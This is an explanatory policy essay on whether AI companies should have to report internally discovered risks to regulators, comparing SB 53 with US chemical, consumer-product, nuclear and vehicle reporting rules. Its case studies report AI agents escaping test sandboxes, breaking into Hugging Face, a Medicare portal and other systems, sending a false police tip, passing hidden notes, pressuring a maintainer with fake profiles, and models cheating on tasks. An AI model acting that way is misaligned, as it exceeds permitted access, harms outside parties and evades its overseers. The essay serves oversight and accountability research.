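# Requiring AI companies to report internally discovered risks to regulators

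## The duty and the gap it is meant to fill

A duty to report internally discovered risks legally obliges a company to tell a public authority about dangers it finds in its own products or practices. Such rules are recent for AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and applies to developers of models that take exceptional amounts of computing power to train. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act also contains reporting duties. The United States has no federal equivalent. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters guide to the law, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The United States is not unusual in lacking such rules. The World Internet Conference's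 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30 per cent of them.

Most existing rules apply once something has gone wrong. It is much less settled whether a company should have to report a risk it discovers before anything has gone wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at a large AI company is testing a model that will go on sale in five weeks. She trained as a virologist, and she asks the model for help with a stage of growing a dangerous virus at which beginners usually fail. The model gives useful answers to that question and to most of her variations on it. She writes up the result and takes it to her manager, who replies that the filters planned for the public version should catch such requests and mentions that a competitor is launching the same month.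 The company keeps its launch date. Nobody has been harmed, nobody outside the company has used the model, and no safeguard has failed, since the test version had none. Californian law probably doesn't require the company to tell anyone before launch day.

### How a danger comes to light and how word of it gets out

The virologist's result came from a test, which is the most orderly way for a company to learn of a danger, but there are other ways. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) lists evidence a developer could draw on when it reports on its own use of its models, including capability tests, logs of misbehaviour from monitoring systems, and records of security violations by staff. A formal risk assessment combines such evidence and may reveal a danger that no single test showed. Some dangers come to light only because an employee notices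 them. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that during his three years at OpenAI there were long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Much of this happens while the public does not know the model exists. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, though they add that more recent models have probably had shorter periods of internal use.

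Information of this kind can leave the company in four ways. The law may require the company to report it. The company may disclose it voluntarily, in a call to an official or in the safety document it publishes alongside the model. An employee may report it without going through the company. Or an outside testing organisation to which the company has given access may find the same thing and disclose it, as the nonprofit METR did in 2026 when it reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

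In the invented case, the people who kept the launch date would also decide whether to disclose the risk voluntarily. The virologist could report it only by risking her career on her own judgement, and an evaluator can examine only the models it has access to. A legal duty requires the company to report the risk whether or not it wants to, although it still relies on the company to recognise what it has found and admit it.

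### Findings and events

The virologist has a *risk finding*, which is information inside a company indicating that a model or practice could cause serious harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. An *incident* is an event in which harm occurred or a safeguard failed. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OpenAI case would have been a near miss if an engineer had happened to shut the machines down for maintenance just as the agents were looking for a way out.

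Usage varies between the statutes and the research. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and distinguish incidents from "issues". An issue begins as a hazard, a dangerous condition in the system itself, and becomes a situation when the system interacts with the outside world. In their terms, the virologist has found a hazard, which will become a situation when the system is launched.

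Every reporting law needs a *trigger*, a condition that obliges the company to report. An *event trigger* requires something to have happened, while a *finding trigger* requires only that the company has learned of a danger. Most of the dispute over reporting duties is about which of the two to use. Wei and Heim observe that research on AI governance generally supports incident reporting. Events are fairly easy to legislate about because they have dates, leave traces, and have victims who may complain even if the company doesn't report. A finding exists only because somebody looked, so a company can have fewer findings by looking less. Findings also range from one alarming transcript to a replicated study, so a law that relies on them must specify how much evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts as the company's.

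In return, the finding trigger provides time, because the authorities would hear of the virology result while the company could still postpone the launch or strengthen the filters. An event trigger set at the level of mass harm provides very little time. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government and the public would learn hardly anything they did not already know.

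### Why oblige the company at all

The strongest reason for a reporting duty is that only the company has the information. Regulators can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, press coverage and independent research, but a model in internal use generates none of these. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. SB 53 starts from this imbalance. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the job of checking. The paper concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

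A company whose model helped cause an epidemic would face lawsuits and might not survive them, but most of the harm would fall on people who had never been its customers. Economists call such harms externalities, and they are a standard reason to regulate. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied this argument to advanced models. They judged that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently, and proposed disclosure rules and whistleblower protection so that regulators could see what developers were doing. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper notes that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim.

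Competition makes companies even less willing to disclose risks. Saunders testified that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and that the whole industry has the same incentives. He is a single witness, and he resigned because he had lost faith in the company, but the argument does not depend on his testimony. A company that volunteers bad news invites scrutiny that its quieter rivals escape, and Arnold and Llerena expect this to happen for as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary. A duty that binds every developer removes much of that disadvantage.

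All of this is stronger evidence that governments lack information than that a reporting duty would supply it in a form they could use. Most objections to a duty concern the second claim.

One concern is that some developers might test less rigorously if the law made them hand over their test results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) concedes this, although it favours reporting. It also identifies an opposite effect, since a developer that must show its results has less to gain from rushing. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the law sets a minimum of testing that companies cannot avoid.

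Another problem is the volume of reports. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low will flood the recipient with reports of doubtful use. They cite an estimate from medicine that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, and a large laboratory could easily produce troubling test results in even greater numbers. A regulator with a small staff might then miss the virologist's report even though the company had filed it.

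The remaining objection is that reports could leak or expose the company to legal liability. A useful report of the virology result would have to describe what the model can do and perhaps which questions brought it out, and a malicious reader would want that information. The report might also expose trade secrets, damage the company's reputation, or serve as evidence against it in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest restricting who receives which details and adding a *safe harbour*, a rule that limits the legal consequences for whoever makes a report.

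Volume and leaks are largely problems of drafting and administration. The worry about testing is more serious, because a duty that discouraged companies from looking for risks would keep them from producing the information it was meant to collect. This worry applies much more to finding triggers than to event triggers, because a company can avoid a finding by not running a virology test, but skipping the test would not prevent an epidemic.

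### From voluntary promises to SB 53

The first attempt to get such information from companies relied on voluntary pledges. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), which contains the text of the pledges, committed the signatories to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and to publishing safety results with each significant public release. It committed them only to "work toward information sharing" with governments about dangerous capabilities,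 with no deadline and no named recipient. The administration described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. An executive order later that year required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their red-team results, which is close to a finding trigger, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues outlined what a full reporting system could look like. Developers would report test results, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities to government, independent experts and one another. They would share details of how they train their models only with government. To prevent free-riding, a developer would receive other developers' safety information only if it contributed its own. The scheme could begin voluntarily, with each company paying a deposit that it would recover by taking part in good faith, or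 it could become law, with safe harbours for honest reporters and penalties for false reports. The appendix on biosecurity covers evidence that a model can instruct someone in acquiring or making a dangerous pathogen, which is almost exactly what the invented virologist found. Kolt and colleagues left open when a company should report, whether a fixed number of days before release or when a model crosses some threshold of capability.

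In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that companies held substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and had "only weak obligations" to share it with governments. Confidentiality agreements kept employees from disclosing it themselves, and ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were legal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though the company backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The signatories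 called on companies to stop penalising criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure where other processes had failed, but they did not ask for a law requiring the companies themselves to report.

SB 53 came closer to granting the employees' request than to enacting the scheme of Kolt and his co-authors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single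 incident of a listed kind. The protection applies even if no one has committed a crime or breached the statute, so the virologist would very likely qualify for it.

Her employer has no matching obligation. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI, the Act places responsibility for disclosing catastrophic risks on "an unclearly-defined subset of employees" and does not require the company to report the same danger to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports. Companies must report critical safety incidents, but three of the four kinds require actual harm and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer. The employee protections do not cover outside evaluators or contractors, who often do this sort of testing. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words,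 as Arnold and Llerena note, so a company's duty to report incidents has the same limits there.

The gap fits poorly with the Legislature's stated purpose. The Legislature found that incident reporting lets the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Such a capability has just emerged in the virologist's laboratory, though no incident has occurred.

Two other provisions narrow the gap without closing it. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, but the virologist is worried about what customers will do. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, but it may do so on the day of release, and a memo that reached only one manager may never have become part of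 a formal assessment. Unless the company has promised more in its published safety framework, the state will learn of the virology result before launch only if the company, the virologist or an outside evaluator chooses to disclose it.

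## What companies did when the decision was theirs

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had to decide whom to tell after their models broke into other organisations' computers during testing or training. The law gave them little direction. Fischer and Presta (*AI Goes Off Script*, CEPA think tank, 2026) judged that no such breakout clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The companies' conduct is therefore fairly good evidence of what they do when reporting is mostly up to them.

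### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face breach, so the dates are unusually clear. The company ran its hacking tests in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's report, the first warnings came more than a month before the breach at Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day they told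 JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents whose owner was still unknown. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. When they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of them and had come across one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation. In the blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called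 this his favourite detail of the affair.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that day what it had found, and disclosed the findings publicly on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) described them as preliminary and said it was sharing them early to help defenders understand what had happened. It added updates on 28 and 29 July. It also reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which later judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

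OpenAI published quickly, two days after the alert, but Hugging Face had already gone public and held evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long.

### The Medicare email

After the breach, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and test runs for other organisations that its models might have affected. By 12 August it had found an intrusion in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an experimental model was trying to work out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It couldn't get the figures, so it broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own, but that it had found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's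 medical records (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

OpenAI reported a security flaw to Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of documents tabled in parliament. Nobody at the agency saw the email for about 36 hours. Its security staff began checking the report after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

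The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach on 24 September, Australian time (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He complained about the delay, saying it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

OpenAI's models had also overstepped on three other Australian government websites. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the prime minister's announcement made the news. The institute's case was closer to a near miss, because the agents failed to get past the access controls and apparently downloaded only public material.

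### Claude and Gemini

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* describes how the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic found three cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The company published the results on 30 July.

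PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes the company as saying that testing comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what a model can do. That reasonably explains why accidents happen in tests, but not why these went unnoticed. In a letter of 10 August, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had observed anything unusual before 23 July, presumably the date of discovery. Rep. Casar's office repeated the question in a follow-up letter and complained that Anthropic's response had not addressed it.

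Anthropic's next disclosure, on 9 October, was that a Claude model had submitted incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one and submitted it, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

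The same disclosure included a false tip to the police. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented account of having seen someone in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two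 months.

Google volunteered the least information. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

| Case | Event | Company noticed | Company told those affected or an authority | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
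| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents at three other Australian agencies | June | Mid-August | 10, 18 and 24 September | 28 September, when OpenAI named them |
| Gemini at three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months |
| Claude at three organisations | At least one in June | Around 23 July | Unclear | 30 July |
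| Claude's visa applications | May and August | Unclear | Date unclear; Anthropic reported them itself | 9 October |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

### Not noticing

The Philadelphia police objected to a delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic didn't notice the tip for about ten weeks, and the police heard within a week or two after that. Hoefer identifies at least three separate delays in the episode, and a reporting deadline usually limits only the one that starts at discovery. The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for 55 days. The first visa application came roughly three months before the other 19, and Anthropic could have prevented those if it had caught the first in May.

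A reporting duty doesn't directly fix this, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring can even comply more easily. A duty to monitor would help more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that in August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier. One expert in the article suspected that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller rivals would struggle to pay for such safeguards. That may well be true, but a reporting duty alone still wouldn't require companies to look for incidents.

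The Hugging Face case is more awkward because people at OpenAI had noticed early signs of the problem. An internal team knew about the message board in May, on-call staff knew about it in June, and responders knew about the compromised server by 5 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages, and in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

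An event trigger tied to outside harm would not have required a report at that stage, but a finding trigger might have required one on or soon after 5 July, six days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The dates give reason to doubt that a report alone would have prevented the breach.

Someone at OpenAI would first have had to see the discovery as a sign of danger and not just as the cause of an outage, and a regulator would then have had to act within days. A reporting requirement is more likely to help inside the company, because a manager who has to decide whether a compromised server is reportable must ask what the agents were doing there, preferably before testing resumes. OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, and on who decides whether to pause work or notify outsiders.

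### Knowing and waiting

OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 28 September it apologised for the intrusions and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched the handling, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes its admission that its first responses "fell short".

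A company can reasonably want to finish its investigation before reporting. An early report may be wrong, and a false alarm wastes a government's time and embarrasses the company. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and some of them presumably looked worse at first than they turned out to be.

In this case, though, the wait achieved very little. The five-paragraph email told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but the company's statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The flaw was also still there when the agency checked in mid-September, so anyone else who found it could probably have used it during those four weeks. OpenAI had shown it could report early when it told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software within a day, and when it published preliminary findings about Hugging Face and corrected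 them as it went along.

News of the breach may have spread slowly inside OpenAI too. Bot Mutiny cites a *Guardian* report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may have chosen not to raise it, or he may not have known about it some three weeks after his security team recorded it.

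Of the three failures, waiting is the one a reporting duty could best fix, because a deadline makes a company report even if it thinks its investigation is incomplete. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August. Under the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will apply from the start of 2027, the deadline would have been 15 August. But the intrusion probably fell outside all three laws, and a report to a Californian agency would not by itself have reached the Australian government. Emailing the same inbox sooner would not have solved everything either, because the Australian government took so long to pass the news upwards.

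### Deciding not to tell

A company may also learn of a danger and choose to say nothing, as the manager did in the hypothetical about the virologist. None of the cases in the table is a clear example. The Gemini case comes closest, because Google told the public only after a newspaper asked, and outsiders can't know whether it would have done so otherwise.

A company's public silence, however, is weak evidence of concealment. Google may have warned the three companies privately, and there are decent reasons to keep a victim's security problems out of the press. OpenAI's technical report withholds the name of one company whose service the agents misused, and OpenAI promised to notify the owners of affected services directly. For a reporting duty, it matters more whether a company told the victims and the authorities, and it is unclear whether Google did.

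In a company inclined to stay silent, an employee who wanted to report could cite a legal duty, whereas the virologist could only appeal to her manager's conscience. A company willing to break the law could still hide what it knew, so the duty's effectiveness would depend on penalties and a realistic chance that an employee, a victim or an outside tester would expose the company. The duty would prevent some deliberate silence, but it would be much more effective against delay.

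### The cases that stay hidden

This evidence covers only cases that became public, often by chance. Hugging Face caught its intruder and published an account. The Gemini case came out after a newspaper asked Google about it. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions because the Hugging Face breach prompted it to look, and Anthropic looked because OpenAI had gone public. A developer that never searched its old test runs would not appear in the table, whatever its models had done. Anthropic has three rows partly because it searched and published the results, so the number of known incidents is a poor measure of how safe a company is.

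The list appears to be incomplete. Merken and Scarcella mention further incidents that outside researchers identified and that allegedly involved agents linked to OpenAI. The first congressional letter to Anthropic, from the Office of Rep. Casar, describes another incident, which the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

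The selection of cases probably distorts the delays as well. If a company discovers an intrusion and never discloses it, there is no notice date to record, so companies' overall record is likely to be worse than the table suggests. There is also some bias the other way, because prompt, private warnings to victims rarely make the news, while badly handled cases do.

The table contains no risk findings like the virologist's, which is its largest gap. The closest real example is OpenAI's discovery in early July that agents had compromised one of its servers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), company executives described that episode publicly in August, while explaining the breach that followed it.

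## How other industries require companies to report dangers they find

American law requires some companies to report dangers they discover, not only accidents. A chemical manufacturer that discovers a solvent causes birth defects in rats must normally tell the federal government within 30 days, even if the solvent has never hurt a person. Similar duties cover consumer products, components for nuclear plants, and motor vehicles. The regulations or official guidance for all four date from 1977 or 1978, so there is a long record of how companies behave under them.

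### What counts as a reportable finding

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published guidance on how it interprets those words in the Federal Register (2003). The EPA treats the guidance as advice, but the duty itself is binding.

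Under the guidance, whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious and how likely the effect is. EPA considers cancer, birth defects and death so serious that the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. The company should not wait for proof, and preliminary results from an unfinished study can be reportable if they reliably link the effect to the chemical. The company may not count the chemical's economic or social benefits when it decides whether the risk is substantial.

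Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act likewise requires companies to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaches a safety standard, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) tells companies to report if in doubt and not to wait for an injury, because when a defect first appears, nobody usually knows how many people it will affect. Unlike EPA, the Commission considers a product's usefulness when deciding whether it is defective. For example, a knife can injure someone badly, but the Commission doesn't consider it defective for that reason, because a knife has to be sharp to be useful.

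That difference would matter for AI, because a model that can talk a beginner through a difficult stage of growing a virus is useful to vaccine researchers for the same reason that it is dangerous. Under the consumer product test, the virologist's employer could argue that the benefits made the risk reasonable and that it had nothing to report. It could not argue this under the chemical test, which seems the better model for a reporting duty. The consumer product test lets the company weigh the benefits against the risk before it reports, and that is the judgement the regulator wants to check.

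*Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (10 CFR Part 21), the nuclear rules published on the government's eCFR website, requires a supplier to look first for "deviations", which are departures from the technical requirements in a purchase contract or an approved design. The supplier must then evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. An engineer can usually tell whether a valve meets its specification without deciding how dangerous the valve is, so the process starts before anyone has to make a difficult judgement.

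Vehicle manufacturers have the most discretion over whether to report. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer must notify the government and the owners if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. A company that has not made that decision can therefore claim that it had no duty to report. In the 1980s, a federal court held that the duty also applies to a manufacturer that should have made that decision, but the government then has to prove what the company should have concluded and when.

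Most of these duties would not have covered the virologist's result, however they describe risk. The consumer product duty covers goods that a company has distributed. The vehicle duty starts once the vehicle has left the manufacturer's direct control, and the nuclear duty mostly concerns parts that a supplier has delivered or offered to a customer. Only the chemical duty clearly extends to unreleased products. EPA's guidance counts making a substance for research and development, or only for the company's own use, as commercial manufacture. Such manufacture is the closest existing parallel to a developer's internal use of a model, which an AI statute copied from the consumer or vehicle rules would not cover.

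### How long a company may take

EPA gives a company 30 calendar days to report after it obtains the information, including any time spent investigating. In emergencies, such as a spill that seriously threatens people, the company should telephone as soon as it knows. The ordinary limit was 15 working days until 2003, when EPA lengthened it after companies had asked for more time, although the statute still requires companies to report "immediately".

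The Consumer Product Safety Commission interprets the requirement to report "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the information is not clearly reportable, the company may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the Commission assumes the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found, so the company does not benefit from investigating slowly or half-heartedly.

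Nuclear suppliers have 60 days to evaluate a deviation. If they need longer, they must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report by that deadline, describing the problem and stating when they will finish. If the evaluation finds a defect, the supplier must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person must notify the NRC within two days of being told, and in writing within 30. The 60 days run from "discovery", which the rules define as the completion of the document that first identifies the deviation. Inspectors can verify that date, but a supplier that is slow to write up a problem gets more time.

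Vehicle manufacturers have the loosest timetable overall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's rules, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), give them five working days to report a defect once it is determined to be safety related, but set no fixed limit on how long they may take to determine this.

| | Trigger | Time to investigate | Deadline | Who is personally responsible | Maximum civil penalty (roughly, 2025 levels) |
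|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | None beyond the deadline | 30 calendar days; at once in emergencies | Senior officials in charge of reporting; employees who grasp the significance, unless they use a proper internal procedure | $50,000 per violation per day |
| Consumer products: section 15(b) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion that a product breaches a standard, has a potentially hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk | Normally up to 10 working days | 24 hours | The chief executive signs, or delegates in writing | $120,000 per violation; $17.15 million for a related series |
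| Nuclear suppliers: Part 21 | Information reasonably indicating a defect or breach that could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days, then an interim report | 2 days after the responsible officer is told; written report within 30 days | A director or responsible officer | $370,000 per violation per day |
| Vehicles: defect rules | The manufacturer learns of a defect and decides it is safety related | No fixed limit | 5 working days after that decision | No named officer; the manufacturer reports | $28,000 per violation; $139 million for a related series |

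These time limits may not be strict enough for AI. The ordinary chemical deadline would have allowed OpenAI 30 days to report the Medicare intrusion, about as long as it took. The consumer product timetable would have required OpenAI to report by about 3 September, a week earlier than it did, even if it had used all the time allowed for passing the news upwards and investigating. Under the chemical deadline, a regulator could have received the virologist's result as late as five days before the launch.

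### What the rules ask of employees

Section 8(e) places a duty on individual scientists as well as on the company. Any officer or employee who is capable of appreciating the significance of the information is personally obliged to see that EPA receives it. A company can lift that burden from its staff, but only by running a proper internal procedure. According to the Federal Register guidance, the procedure must:

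- specify what information employees must submit;
- explain how to submit it and to which official;
- warn them of the federal penalties for failing to report;
- promptly tell each employee in writing what the company did with the report, and, if it did not pass the report to EPA, that the employee has a protected right to do so.

An employee who has used such a procedure has met the duty to report. If the company has no procedure, an employee who tells a manager remains responsible until EPA has the information. The officials in charge of reporting stay personally liable in either case.

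This is the most useful of the four regimes' ideas for anyone worried about what happens to warnings inside a company. It gives the employer a reason to build an internal channel, because without one its scientists may have to go to the government. The employee also gets an answer. Under a similar rule, the virologist's company would have had to tell her in writing that it had decided not to report, and that she could do so herself.

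The consumer product rules focus more on what the company knows than on what its employees must do. The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as knowing something once the information reaches an official or employee who could reasonably be expected to understand what it means. It normally allows five working days for the information to reach the chief executive or whoever handles reporting. Under this rule of *imputed knowledge*, a company cannot defend itself by saying that its chief executive was never told.

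The Commission also assumes that a company knows whatever it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints and other warnings. Such a rule could help with the failures to notice problems that were so common in 2026, since a developer that ignored its own alerts could not use its ignorance as an excuse. It would not settle every case, because knowledge about AI systems is often scattered among people who each have only a piece that looks harmless. The on-call staff at OpenAI who traced the alert of 27 June to a hacking test saw only part of what was going on, and a company in that position would argue, fairly, that none of them could have appreciated its significance.

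In the nuclear industry, the law makes a few senior people responsible for reporting. A *responsible officer* is a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the regulated activity. The officer may ask someone else to send the notice but stays responsible for it, and one who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a civil penalty. Because the penalty applies only to knowing failures, executives could be tempted to avoid learning about problems, which is presumably why suppliers must also have procedures for informing them within five working days.

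Suppliers must display the rules and their own procedures prominently where the work is done. They must also keep their evaluations for at least five years and let the NRC inspect them. This includes evaluations that found nothing to report, which would otherwise leave no record outside the company. Employees can call the NRC directly, and the law lets the agency withhold their identity.

The vehicle regulations do not make a specific officer responsible for reporting or set a deadline for engineers' knowledge to reach management. But they require the manufacturer's report to include a chronology of the main events behind its decision, with the dates on which it received warranty claims and field reports. If a manufacturer reports late but honestly, its report will therefore contain much of the evidence that it was late.

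### What companies did under these duties

DuPont used PFOA, a persistent synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers there and found that the chemical had passed from at least one of them to her fetus. A few years later it found PFOA in drinking water near the plant. DuPont did not report either result to the EPA at the time. The EPA learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont on behalf of a local farming family.

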